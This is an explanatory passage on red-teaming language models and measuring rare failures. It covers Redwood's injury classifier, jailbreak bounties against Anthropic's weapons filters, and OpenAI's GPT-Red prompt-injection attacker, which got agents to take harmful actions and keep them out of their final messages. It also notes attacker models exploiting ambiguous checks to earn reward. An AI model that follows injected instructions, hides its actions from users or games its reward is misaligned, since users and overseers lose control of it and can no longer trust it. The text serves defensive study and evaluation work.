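No formula determines whether a sentence in a story describes an injury, or whether a chatbot's answer would help someone make a weapon, so a program that searches for such failures can't check whether it has found one. Copying a seed's label to an altered version is riskier with text than with images, because changing one word can reverse the meaning. Many failures are also too different from any seed to be found this way. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, point out that most automatic attacks on language models either rely on a program that can compute the right answer or make only small changes and assume that the answer stays the same.

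A person needs neither, because whoever thinks up an input can usually see whether the model got it wrong. Red-teaming, a deliberate attempt to make a model fail so that its developers can fix the failure, traditionally works this way. It can show that a failure exists without estimating how common it is. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) calls this an existence proof and accepts it as an aim in its own right.

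Adversarial NLI (2019) and Dynabench (2021) used this kind of search to build tests. People wrote inputs that fooled a current language model, and those inputs became a harder test for later models. Ziegler and colleagues note that in most of this early work, the models were weak enough at their tasks that people fooled them easily without help.

### A filter for injuries in stories

Ziegler and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, deliberately chose a simple task. A language model reads three sentences of fan fiction and writes a fourth. A classifier then estimates the probability that the new sentence contains an injury, and if the estimate is too high, the system discards the sentence and generates another. The system fails when it outputs a sentence that contains an injury.

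The appendix to *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* gives the full definition of an injury in a paragraph, and the labellers also had a separate document of edge cases. To count as injurious, a sentence must introduce a new injury to a living person or animal, or reveal that a known injury is worse than the reader would have expected. The injury must be at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, and illness and death count. The labellers judge by "the most natural interpretation of the text", a test that a verifier can't apply.

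The final system discards any sentence with an estimated probability of describing an injury above about 0.2%. This strict threshold also removes about a quarter of the harmless sentences, but people who compared the filtered stories with unfiltered ones rated them about equally good.

Three rounds of attack followed the initial training. In the first and third rounds, contractors could submit a snippet (three sentences and a continuation) if the classifier put the probability of an injury below 5% and they believed the snippet contained one. In the second round, GPT-3 paraphrased snippets from the first, and the team kept the paraphrases that the classifier let through. Contractors labelled the results, and after each round the team trained a new classifier on all the data collected so far.

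| Round | Source of the snippets | Number used in training | Labelled as injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contractors without tools | 1,492 | 46% |
| 2 | Paraphrases by GPT-3 | 12,514 | 21% |
| 3 | Contractors with tools | 4,904 | 62% |

The last column shows why attackers shouldn't judge their own work. They believed that every snippet they submitted contained an injury, but in the first round fewer than half were labeled as containing one. Some of the rest may have been labeled "Unsure", and the others were false alarms that the classifier was right to let through.

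The paraphrases also show that pseudo-labels can be unreliable. Copying labels from the snippets that GPT-3 started from would have mislabeled at least a quarter of the paraphrases, even if those snippets were no more injurious than the first round as a whole. The selection probably made this worse, because the classifier was more likely to flag a paraphrase that kept the injury, leaving a disproportionate share that had lost it.

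For the third round, the team added two aids to the page where contractors wrote their attacks. One highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's score. The other offered replacements for any word the contractor clicked on, sorted by how far each would lower the score. A second language model proposed the replacements so they would fit the sentence. A gradient attack uses much the same information, but here a person chose among the changes and checked that the text still described an injury.

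The team measured robustness by the working time needed to find one failure. Contractors clocked in and out, and in the main test the team gave each contractor a randomly chosen classifier every day without saying which one it was. The table shows the average minutes per failure, with 95% intervals.

| Classifier | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Before the three rounds | 20 (16–24) | 13 (12–14) |
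| After the three rounds | 44 (31–67) | 26 (24–29) |

Attacking and retraining the classifier roughly doubled the time contractors needed to attack it successfully, with or without the tools. The tools cut that time by 35% for the first classifier and 41% for the last, and contractors found the work much more frustrating without them.

A tool-assisted snippet counted as a failure only after two other contractors had labelled it, with a third to break ties. These labellers found an injury in 84% of the 1,584 snippets from this test. Relying on the attackers' judgment alone would have made the classifiers look easier to break than they were.

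The attack snippets were harder to label than ordinary ones. According to the appendix, two labellers disagreed on 10.2% of the attack snippets and 0.39% of the ordinary ones. The lower figure is weak evidence that labellers agreed about injuries, because only 2,447 of the 100,033 ordinary snippets contained one. The 391 disagreements come to about one for every six snippets with an injury.

### Why doubling the time wasn't enough

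Redwood Research's project aimed for a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never let an injury through. In *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, the team admits that the project fell well short and that its first public account was too positive.

On the ordinary snippets, the original and final classifiers each missed two of the 2,447 injuries. The team's estimate of the failure rate went from 3.0 to 2.2 per 100,000 accepted sentences, but the intervals run from 0 to 7.0 and from 0 to 5.6. With so few failures, a real halving of the rate could easily have gone unnoticed.

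The final classifier still made glaring mistakes. After the paper came out, a team member used the tools to write a continuation in which a character unmistakably dies a violent death, and the classifier assigned a 0.10% probability to an injury. Finding this example took about 40 minutes. This was a single search by someone who knew the system well, so the time isn't directly comparable to the contractors' average of 26 minutes, but it suggests that an attacker could find a clear failure within an hour.

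The contractors rarely wrote anything so clear. In a typical snippet, a remark only hints that a character killed someone the day before. Redwood Research blames its own instructions, which asked contractors to get the score as low as possible while keeping the injury. The easiest way is to write about something that barely counts as an injury. The classifier therefore trained mostly on borderline cases, and the doubling from 13 to 26 minutes mainly measures how hard borderline cases are to find.

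The team also suspects that the classifier learned to recognise the style of the attacks. With an ordinary threshold of 50%, it would have classified as harmless more than 99% of the third-round snippets held back from training, although most of them contained an injury. Training had probably raised its injury scores for such text slightly, which is enough to cross a threshold of 0.2%, without making it much better at spotting injuries. If so, the training would add little resistance to attacks in a different style.

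More frequent retraining might have helped. Many contractors found a simple tactic and kept using it, and the team updated the classifier only once while collecting the third round. Retraining after every small batch would have made each tactic stop working sooner and pushed the contractors to look for others. The instructions matter at least as much, because people look for what they are asked to find. An expert who wants to know about serious failures should reward severity and use the score only to decide which submissions qualify.

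### Counting rare failures

Time per failure is a usable measure when contractors find a failure every half hour, but a whole programme may find only a handful in a better-defended system. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports on four versions of the filters that Anthropic puts around its Claude models to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic paid outsiders bounties, with a maximum of $25,000 to $35,000 depending on the campaign, to look for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets past the safeguards on most questions in a field.

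The attackers tried to get answers to eight forbidden questions. The team recorded a high-risk vulnerability if one strategy produced answers to at least six of them, and language models judged that each of those answers had at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

The oldest version checks the user's message and the model's reply separately, while the exchange classifier checks them together. The two-stage version screens everything with a classifier that needs little compute and passes suspicious exchanges to a better one. The production version does the first screening with a very small classifier that reads the model's internal activity.

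These counts need error bars, so the last column below gives a 95% range for each rate, calculated from the published counts. The calculation assumes that vulnerabilities turn up independently and at a constant rate, which means the number found in a given number of queries follows a Poisson distribution.

| Version | Vulnerabilities | Queries | Per million queries | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
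| Previous generation | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10.0–32.0 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1.1–32.0 |
| Two-stage | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 2.9–20.5 |
| Production | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1–28.1 |

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the exchange classifier is substantially more robust than the previous generation because its rate is less than half as high. But the ranges overlap almost completely. Overlapping ranges don't rule out a real difference, so a direct test is needed. The exchange classifier received about a quarter of the two systems' combined queries, so if both were equally robust, it would have ended up with two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities about one time in four.

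The three newer versions together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If they were no better than the older design, a difference this large in their favour would occur by chance a little under 5% of the time. This is fair evidence that the newer designs are better as a group, but the counts provide almost no evidence about which of the three is best.

Even these calculations overstate the certainty of the results, because queries aren't independent. One person may send thousands while developing a single idea, and someone who has found one hole may quickly find another near it. The number of queries is also an odd measure of effort. To exclude people using the free access for something else, the team counted only users who had more than 5% of their queries refused. A filter that refuses less therefore has fewer users counted, which raises its apparent failure rate.

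For the last two versions, the team also replaced half of the questions, raised the top reward, and gave attackers practice questions with the marking scheme. These changes should have made the attackers more effective, so the newer filters may be better than they look from the raw rates.

The attackers who didn't take part matter more than any of this. No one in the bounty programme found a strategy that got detailed answers to all eight questions from the two-stage version. Experts outside the programme did, though Cunningham and colleagues say this took substantial effort and automated tools. The count of zero from 569,000 queries therefore applied only to the people who sent them. More queries from the same people would have narrowed the statistical range without revealing the problem.

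People also attack parts of a system that no one thought to include in the test. During development and red-teaming, Anthropic found that bugs in the surrounding software could let forbidden answers through no matter how good the classifier was. A proof about the classifier alone would not have caught these bugs.

### When attackers write programs

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) compares attackers who automate their work with those who type every attempt. It covers 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on Crucible, a public site where people try to get protected language models to reveal a secret or break a rule. Automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%.

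These percentages count cases, each being one user working on one of the 30 challenges, and a case is a success if the user ever solved the challenge. Only 1.97% of individual attempts succeeded. The automated group contains the 347 cases in which the user automated any part of the work. In 187 of them, the user also worked by hand. These mixed cases succeeded 63.1% of the time, compared with 76.9% for pure automation. People probably switch methods when they are struggling with a challenge, so the lower rate doesn't mean that working by hand was harmful.

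An automated session averaged 472.5 attempts and a manual one 8.0, and the difference in volume alone could produce a large gap. If each attempt has an independent chance $p$ of success, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

If each attempt has a success probability $p$ of 1%, the chance of at least one success is 8% in eight attempts and 99% in 472. The attacker with the script can therefore succeed more often without better ideas, simply by making more attempts. This calculation is simplified, since people learn from their failures and may come back for several sessions, but it shows that a success rate means little without the number of attempts.

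Chouldechova and colleagues found the same problem in published comparisons of attack methods, where one side sometimes gets hundreds of tries and the other gets one. They tried each forbidden request 50 times without any attack method and succeeded on 83% of the requests, according to their automatic judge. An earlier study had reported 88% for the best of 17 methods on the same model, using a slightly different judge. Judging errors can also distort comparisons, as in one of their examples, where two equally vulnerable systems score 60% and 46% only because the judge makes different mistakes on each.

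Crucible's users also chose their own methods. People who write attack scripts are probably more skilled and more determined than those who don't. Mulla and colleagues had to infer who was automating. For example, they labelled any session with more than 1,000 requests as automated, so they may have included some very persistent people who were working by hand.

Successful attacks took people a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 minutes for automation. This comparison has the opposite bias, because people are unlikely to write a script for a puzzle they can solve in two minutes. The researchers recommend that people come up with promising ideas and programs try out variations. This advice is sensible, although in these data the people who combined manual and automated attacks did worse than those who only automated, for unknown reasons.

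### GPT-Red

On Crucible, a person still wrote the script, but in July 2026 OpenAI announced GPT-Red, a language model it had trained to attack other models. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI trained the model mainly on prompt injection, in which text from an outsider, such as an email or a web page, gets an AI agent to do something its user never asked for. GPT-Red was rewarded for each valid failure it caused, and the models it attacked were rewarded for resisting and finishing their work. Both sides improved together during training, which used about as much computation as the comparable stage of training OpenAI's main models.

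OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that its automated attacker succeeded in 84% of the scenarios in a test where people had succeeded in 13%. The target was GPT-5.1, and OpenAI ran the test on its own copy of a public competition.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, for a share of $40,000 in prizes. They succeeded 8,648 times. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, keep any sign of it out of the agent's final message.

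The competition wasn't designed to measure people's best performance. Participants chose which models and scenarios to work on, so some received much less effort than others, and a few skilled people strongly influenced the results. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) warns against using the average participant in an open contest as the human standard, because most entries may come from beginners or from people who repeatedly submit the same thing.

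Across all the models tested, people as a group succeeded in more than half of the combinations of model and scenario, well above 13%. Dziemian and colleagues built a benchmark of 2,679 successful attacks, taking at most nine from each combination, so at least 298 of at most 533 combinations had a success. GPT-5.1 may have been harder to attack than most of the other models, but the 13% may also measure something different. OpenAI's announcement describes it as a share of scenarios, while the paper reports an average success rate for attacks. If it is the average for single attacks written by people, the comparison sets one human attempt against the result of a long automated search.

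Another of the paper's results supports this reading. GPT-5.5, which lacks GPT-Red's special training, did about as well as the human attackers when it had to write an attack without first trying it on the target. It did much better when it could test and revise its attacks on the target. So part of the gap between 13% and 84% comes from practice on the target, and GPT-Red's training accounts for some of the rest. The human competitors could also test their attacks before submitting them, but a program can keep testing without getting tired, for as long as someone pays for the computation.

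A fairer comparison would give GPT-Red and a team of the best human attackers the same rules and the same fixed budget in money or hours. GPT-Red might well still win, because the gap is very large and it also succeeded outside the laboratory. Researchers set it three goals against an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office, and it achieved all three, including cancelling another customer's order. However, GPT-Red had a description of the agent and a simulation to practise on, which a real attacker might lack.

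OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. GPT-Red now succeeds less than 4% of the time in the copied competition. Given Redwood's experience, the new model may have learned to resist only GPT-Red's style of attack. There is some evidence against this, since GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack in the set that people had written for the 2025 competition. The automatic grader reported one success, but a person checked it and found a grading mistake. However, those attacks were old by then, and their writers had never seen GPT-5.6. The model's resistance ranged from just over 50% to 89% on kinds of attack and scenario that the team held back from training. A new contest in which people could adapt their attacks to GPT-5.6 would be a better test.

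### What people still supply

Wallace and colleagues say in a footnote that their result doesn't show GPT-Red is better than people at everything, since people may think of scenarios or whole classes of attack that it misses. The comparison can't test this, because people had fixed the 41 scenarios in advance and success rates measure only how often an attacker reaches a given goal, not whether it can identify goals missing from the list.

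People have often noticed failures that no automatic test covered. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) reports that outside testers of the voice model GPT-4o found it sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's voice. Once they had reported this, OpenAI could write automatic tests for it. OpenAI did something similar with the image generator DALL-E 3, using a language model to turn the testers' prompts into a larger set. It seems a good division of labour to have people find new kinds of failure and programs check for them in every later version.

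People also decide what counts as a valid failure. For each of GPT-Red's training scenarios, someone had to specify which text the attacker could change and what would count as success. Automatic checks rejected attacks that broke these rules, and the researchers reviewed examples to see whether the checks worked. Without such rules, a program trained to earn rewards will find the easiest way to get them. The attacking models often exploited ambiguous instructions, where the checking program recorded a violation that a reasonable person might not regard as one. Training a model on these false alarms would teach it to avoid harmless behaviour.

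Ahmad and colleagues report that one of the main difficulties after a red-teaming campaign is deciding which findings break an existing policy. Sometimes no policy covers the case, and the company has to decide what it wants the model to do, which more searching can't settle. In the verification loop, this is a counterexample that exposes a gap in the specification, and a person has to fill it.

Some harmful outputs can only be recognised by a specialist. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) used automatic detectors to score attacks on goals outside the program's training, and lists this as a limitation. Human judges would have been preferable, but they would have needed the right expertise to tell whether an output would do harm. The contractors in Redwood's study could recognise a broken arm without special expertise, which is one reason the team chose injuries.

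Companies still pay for human attackers. The competition behind the 13% figure is now a regular event, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six runs of it between late 2025 and August 2026. Reflection, which makes Beam, is helping to fund a three-week public bounty on prompt injection that it describes as the largest and most realistic challenge of its kind. OpenAI says it will continue human and third-party red-teaming alongside GPT-Red.

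The work carries risks and difficulties that a success rate doesn't measure. Testers have to think like attackers and read disturbing material, sometimes for weeks, so Ahmad and colleagues recommend mental health support, fair pay and informed consent. The details of a successful attack are also dangerous if they leak. Judging answers gets harder as models improve, because testers need to know more to tell whether an expert-sounding answer about, say, a laboratory procedure is dangerous or merely wrong.

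## Choosing which cases an expert sees

An expert who needs 30 seconds per case can judge 1,200 cases in ten hours, and a verifier can easily produce more than that. Which cases the expert should see depends on whether the labels will be used to train the model or to measure how often it fails. Training usually benefits most from cases that are hard for the model, but the error rate on those cases is a poor guide to the error rate in ordinary use. A random sample of ordinary cases gives a better estimate, but if the model is good, the expert spends nearly all the time on answers that are plainly right.

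### Questions an expert can answer

*Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) studies how a program can learn an unknown set, such as the set of all images that show a 3, by questioning someone who knows it. In a membership query, the program presents one input and asks whether it belongs to the set. In an equivalence query, the program presents a complete rule and asks whether it describes the set exactly. If it doesn't, the person gives an input that the rule misclassifies.

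Angluin's example is poker, where the unknown set contains every pair of hands in which the first beats the second. A membership query might be "Does this pair of twos beat this pair of jacks?" An equivalence query might be "Does the first hand win exactly when it contains two or three cards of equal value?" The expert would answer no and give two hands that break the rule.

Equivalence queries can find the right rule among many candidates in a few steps. Suppose one of a million candidate rules is right. The program proposes the majority vote of the remaining rules. If the vote is wrong about some input, at least half of those rules are wrong about it too, and the program can discard them. About 20 queries are enough, because halving a million 20 times leaves about one.

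Nobody could answer an equivalence query about a neural network, since that would require checking its output on every possible image. Angluin doubts that experts can answer these queries correctly and suggests testing the rule on random labelled examples instead. A verifier can also partly replace equivalence queries by finding counterexamples, and the expert then answers a membership query about each one. But the verifier misses an image of a 3 that has been altered into a 5 if the network still labels it a 3.

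Membership queries can be hard to use in practice. In Angluin's example of X-rays of possible tumours, a program may be able to list the features to ask about but not draw a realistic X-ray that has them. She suggests that broader questions may work better, such as a subset query, which asks whether everything in one set also belongs to another. The robustness loop already depends on a subset query, because an expert who approves ε for a seed image of a 3 agrees that every image within ε of it is also a 3. This answer replaces a huge number of labels, but one exception makes it wrong, so the expert should see some deliberate attempts to turn the 3 into something else before agreeing.

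### Choosing by uncertainty

Uncertainty sampling selects the inputs on which the model is least sure of its answer. *Active Learning*, a set of lecture slides, gives three ways to measure this. If $P(y\mid x)$ is the model's probability for label $y$, and $y_1$ and $y_2$ are its two most probable labels, the program picks the input with

$$\text{the largest } 1-P(y_1\mid x),\qquad \text{the smallest } P(y_1\mid x)-P(y_2\mid x),\qquad \text{or the largest } -\sum_y P(y\mid x)\log P(y\mid x).$$

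The first measure is lack of confidence, the second is a margin between probabilities, and the third is entropy, which is highest when the probability is spread evenly over all the labels. These measures can rank the same images differently. In the table, image A could be a 3 or a 5 (probabilities 0.50 and 0.48, with 0.02 for an 8), while image B could be any of the three (0.40, 0.30 and 0.30).

| Measure | Image A | Image B | Image chosen |
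|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of confidence | 0.50 | 0.60 | B |
| Margin | 0.02 | 0.10 | A |
| Entropy | 0.78 | 1.09 | B |

None of these measures is much help in ranking the closest counterexamples, because the top two labels are nearly tied on all of them.

Query by committee uses several models instead of one. They all train on the labelled data available so far but differ in some way, for instance because each sees a different random part of it. Every model votes on every unlabelled input, and the expert gets the input on which they disagree most. *Active Learning* (2014), another set of slides, measures disagreement by the entropy of the votes:

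$$x^*=\arg\max_x\ -\sum_y \frac{V(y)}{C}\log\frac{V(y)}{C},$$

where $C$ is the number of models and $V(y)$ is the number that vote for label $y$. With ten models, a five-to-five split scores 0.69, a nine-to-one split scores 0.33 and a unanimous vote scores 0.

A committee of models can rank counterexamples because its members have different decision boundaries. If nine of ten models still classify an altered image as a 3, the tenth probably has a local error in its boundary that the expert's label would correct. But models with similar training tend to share mistakes. If all the networks ignore the strokes that turn a 3 into a 5, they would all classify the image as a 3, and the expert would never see it.

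### The best questions get the worst answers

Both methods favour inputs near the decision boundary, where the model learns most from a correct label. But experts are least reliable on these inputs, as Lang and Baum found with their blurred digits.

Yan, Chaudhuri and Javidi (2016), in *Active Learning from Imperfect Labelers*, work out what a program can learn from an expert who may give the right label, give the wrong one, or abstain. They assume that the expert never becomes less likely to abstain as inputs get closer to the true boundary, and that any label the expert gives is right at least half the time.

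In the simplest case, inputs lie on a line and the program searches for the point where the label changes from 0 to 1. It keeps an interval that should contain this point and repeatedly asks the labeller about the inputs a quarter, a half and three quarters of the way along it. If the labels at the quarter point are clearly more often 0 than 1, the boundary is further right, and the program cuts off the left quarter of the interval. It can also cut off that quarter if the labeller abstains clearly more often at the midpoint than at the quarter point, because the boundary must then be nearer the midpoint. Abstentions can therefore locate the boundary even if the labels are uninformative.

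Learning from an expert takes far fewer questions if the expert admits to not knowing instead of guessing. Suppose that an expert's chance of recognising an input equals the input's distance from the boundary. At a distance of 0.01, an expert who otherwise abstains gives about one correct label per 100 questions. An expert who otherwise guesses is right 50.5% of the time, and it takes roughly 10,000 answers to distinguish that advantage of half a percentage point from chance. Yan and colleagues show more generally that finding the boundary to within ε takes about 1/ε questions if the expert abstains and 1/ε² if the expert guesses, ignoring smaller factors.

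Abstentions help locate the boundary only if they become more frequent towards it. If an expert abstains 68% of the time everywhere between 0.2 and 0.4, the abstentions do not show where in that range the boundary lies. Real experts also abstain because an image is blurred or they are tired. *Bayesian Pool-based Active Learning With Abstention Feedbacks* (2017) recommends learning each labeller's pattern of abstentions, which would help separate these causes.

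The theory also assumes that repeated answers are independent. But a person asked the same question again would often repeat their first answer, so "100 questions" has to mean asking 100 people or using 100 slightly different images. This is a practical reason to ask about inputs a little way from the boundary, where one answer is usually enough.

### When a question is worth its price

IADA consults the expert only about counterexamples beyond a fixed distance from their seeds. A rule based on costs is easier to justify. Let $q$ be the chance that a pseudo-label is wrong, $w$ the cost of training on a wrong label, and $c$ the price of asking. Copying the seed's label costs $qw$ on average, and asking an expert who is always right costs $c$. Asking is therefore worthwhile when

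$$qw>c,\qquad\text{or}\qquad q>\frac{c}{w}.$$

If one wrong label is as bad as 20 queries, the program should ask the expert whenever the pseudo-label has more than a 5% chance of being wrong. Suppose a search returns 1,000 counterexamples, of which 800 have a 1% chance of a wrong pseudo-label and 200 have a 15% chance. Copying every label produces 38 errors on average, which is as bad as 760 queries. Asking about every counterexample takes 1,000 queries. Asking only about the 200 risky ones takes 200 queries and leaves eight expected errors among the rest, equivalent to another 160 queries, for a total of 360.

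If the expert is wrong with probability $e$, asking removes only part of the risk, and the condition becomes $q-e>c/w$. With the same prices and an expert who errs 10% of the time, the threshold for $q$ rises from 5% to 15%. Near the boundary both $q$ and $e$ are high, so an expensive expert may not be worth consulting. Copying is also a poor choice when $q$ is high, so the program may do better to leave the case out of training.

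The rule needs an estimate of $q$, which the expert can supply by labelling a random sample of counterexamples at each range of distances. If none of 59 labels in a range has changed, $q$ is below 5% there with 95% confidence, because $0.95^{59}$ is just under 0.05. Retraining changes which counterexamples the search finds, so the estimate will eventually need updating. It is harder to establish $w$. An engineer who can say only that a wrong label is between 10 and 50 times as bad as a query gets a threshold between 2% and 10%. IADA used a distance of 0.01 for both wrist movements and photographs, but even a rough estimate of $q$ for each task would probably have led to two different distances.

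### Learning to defer

The same comparison applies once a model is in use, when the choice is between giving the model's answer and passing the case to a person. In the oldest version, from Chow in 1970, passing a case on carries a fixed penalty, measured as a fraction of the penalty for an error, and the model should answer only if its confidence is at least one minus that fraction. When an error is 20 times as bad as a query, the fraction is 0.05, so the model should answer only when it is at least 95% confident, which is the same as the 5% rule above.

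Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, also take the expert's mistakes into account. They train a classifier $h$, which gives a label, and a rejector $r$, which decides who answers. The aim is to minimise the expected loss of the whole system:

$$\mathbf{E}\Big[\mathbf{1}[h(x)\ne y]\,\mathbf{1}[r(x)=0]+\big(\mathbf{1}[m\ne y]+c(x)\big)\,\mathbf{1}[r(x)=1]\Big].$$

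Here $m$ is the expert's answer, $c(x)$ is the penalty for asking about $x$ as a fraction of the penalty for an error, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the bracketed condition holds and 0 otherwise. The best policy is to defer when the expert's chance of being right exceeds the model's by more than $c(x)$. If $c(x) = 0.05$ and the model has a 90% chance of being right, it should defer to an expert who is right 97% of the time on such cases, but not to one who is right 92% of the time.

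Training the classifier first and adding the deferral rule afterwards can waste the classifier's capacity. Mozannar and Sontag give an example with two groups of cases, a classifier that can draw only a straight boundary, and an expert who is perfect on the larger group. If the classifier is trained alone, it has to fit both groups and will probably fit neither well. Training it together with the deferral rule lets it leave the larger group to the expert and fit the smaller one well.

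To train both at once, they give the network an extra output for "defer" and minimise

$$-\log p_y-\mathbf{1}[m=y]\,\log p_{\text{defer}},$$

where $p_y$ is the network's probability for the correct label. When the expert got a training case right, the second term rewards deferring. When the expert got it wrong, the term vanishes and the network has to learn the label itself. This version treats questions as free, though a price is easy to add. Mozannar and Sontag prove that a network flexible enough to minimise this loss fully makes the same decisions as the best policy. It needs the expert's answers on the training cases, however, and collecting them also takes expert time.

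Content moderation already works roughly this way. Mozannar and Sontag describe how Facebook and other platforms use an algorithm to filter out the obvious violations and leave the rest to human moderators. The evidence from medicine is thinner. Their test on chest X-rays used simulated experts, so it can't show how radiologists would perform if they saw only the cases a model passed on. Those cases would be harder than the usual mix, so a radiologist's past accuracy might overstate how well they would do.

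The rejector also needs to be checked for robustness, because a small change to an input could both make the model confidently wrong and stop it from deferring to the expert. Since "defer" is another output, a verifier can treat it as an acceptable label and search for inputs near the seed on which a wrong label scores higher than both the seed's label and "defer".

### What a clean random sample can prove

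Suppose that an expert checks $n$ random outputs and finds no failures. If the true failure rate were $p$, the chance of this would be $(1-p)^n$. For 95% confidence that the rate is below $p$, this chance has to be at most 5%, which gives

$$n\ \ge\ \frac{\ln 20}{p}\ \approx\ \frac{3}{p}.$$

Showing that failures are rarer than 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 labeled cases with no failures, or 250 hours of labeling at 30 seconds per case. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) point out that near-perfect benchmark scores can hide the difference between 99.9% and 99.999% reliability. By the same calculation, showing 99.9% reliability takes about 3,000 cases with no failures, while showing 99.999% takes about 300,000.

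Measuring a failure rate takes even more labels when failures can occur only in an uncommon kind of case. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, the final filter missed 2 of the 2,447 injuries in the random test set, an observed miss rate of 0.08% with a 95% upper limit of about 0.3%. To find those injuries, contractors labeled 100,033 snippets at least twice each, for a total of more than 200,000 labels. Lowering the limit to 0.03% would have taken about ten times as many labels, or roughly two million, even if the filter had still missed only two injuries.

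Testing again after every round of retraining increases the number of samples needed. If each test has a 5% chance of passing a bad model, the chance that at least one of ten bad models in a row will pass is up to 40%. One remedy is to allow 2.5% for the first test, 1.25% for the second and so on, so that the total stays below 5%. For a rate of 1 in 10,000, the first test then needs about 37,000 clean samples and the tenth about 99,000.

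Mistakes by the expert also start to matter at these rates. If failures occur once in 100,000 outputs and the expert wrongly reports one in 1,000, there will be about 100 false reports for each real failure. Checking every reported failure again removes most of these with little extra work. Failures the expert overlooked are a bigger problem, because nobody checks those outputs again.

### Testing where failures are likely

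Importance sampling tests risky cases more often than they occur and then corrects for having done so. If cases arise with probability $p(x)$ and the tester draws them with probability $q(x)$ instead, the estimated failure rate is

$$\hat P=\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}\frac{p(x_t)}{q(x_t)}\,C_t,$$

where $C_t$ is 1 if test $t$ fails and 0 otherwise. Suppose that a self-driving car crashes on 1 in 100 icy roads and never on dry ones, and that 1% of roads are icy. The overall rate is 1 in 10,000. If the tester makes half of 1,000 test roads icy, about five tests fail. Each failure counts for 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, so the estimate is 5 × 0.02/1,000, which is again 1 in 10,000. Random testing would need 50,000 roads to produce five crashes.

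The estimate can be misleading when the car fails in a way the tester did not expect. Suppose the car also crashes on 1 in 10,000 dry roads, so the true crash rate is about 2 in 10,000. If the test includes only 500 dry roads, there is a 95% chance that none of them produces a crash, which makes the estimate about half the true rate. In the other 5% of tests, a single dry-road crash has a weight of 1.98 and makes the estimate about ten times too high. The estimate is correct on average, but it is usually too low, and the tester cannot tell this from the result.

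The tester also has to know which cases are risky. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) train a network to predict how likely a system is to fail from the starting conditions of a test. The network has to learn from examples of failure, but a good system rarely fails, so they use records from earlier in the system's training, when it failed far more often. They test this on two simulated tasks, driving without hitting a wall and keeping a humanoid upright.

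To find a failure, the program draws many random starting conditions and runs the one with the highest predicted risk. To estimate the failure rate, it accepts each randomly drawn starting condition with probability equal to the square root of its predicted risk. This gives the least variable estimate if the predictions are right. The table compares this with random testing.

| Simulated runs needed | Driving | Humanoid |
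|---|---|---|
| To find one failure, at random | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| To find one failure, with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| To estimate the rate within a factor of three, at random | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| To estimate the rate within a factor of three, with the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

The predictor makes finding a failure up to about 3,000 times faster, but it makes measuring the failure rate only 14 to 34 times faster, because an estimate has to cover every kind of failure and a search needs to find only one. Still, a random test of the humanoid would need more runs than its whole training to have a 95% chance of seeing one fall.

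The method relies on the weaker, earlier versions failing in ways related to the final one. If training removes the old failures and creates a new kind, the predictor selects the wrong cases to test. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside and using their result if they turn up several failures, which at worst doubles the number of tests. This limits wasted effort, but it can still miss a new kind of failure that is too rare for the random tests to find. In these experiments, failures were detected by a simulator. If an expert had to judge each run, 15,000 runs would still be a lot of work.

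### Rare failures of language models

A language model normally chooses its words partly at random, so it can refuse a dangerous request a thousand times and then comply. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

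One method estimates how often a model gives harmful answers by sampling from an unsafe version of it. Adding a fixed vector to the model's internal activity creates this version, which gives harmful answers more often. The method then weights each answer by how much more or less likely the original model was to produce it. The estimates roughly match direct counting with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method requires access to the model's weights, a judge that recognises harm, and an unsafe version that can produce every harmful answer the original could. Some published estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, which the check against 10,000 direct samples can't confirm.

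Their estimates also show how little one prompt reveals about others. The model Phi-4 had an estimated chance of about one in a million of answering a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes harmfully, but a 19% chance for the worst of 25 ordinary rewordings. An expert may therefore learn more from checking many versions of a request than from estimating the risk of one very precisely. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) uses a few quick attempts at each prompt, and the similarities among prompts, to decide which ones to test more.

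Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, measure failures that extra training was supposed to remove. If $p_M$ gives the next-word probabilities before this training and $p_N$ gives them after it, they define a family of models by

$$\log p_\alpha=\log p_M+\alpha\,(\log p_M-\log p_N)-\log Z,$$

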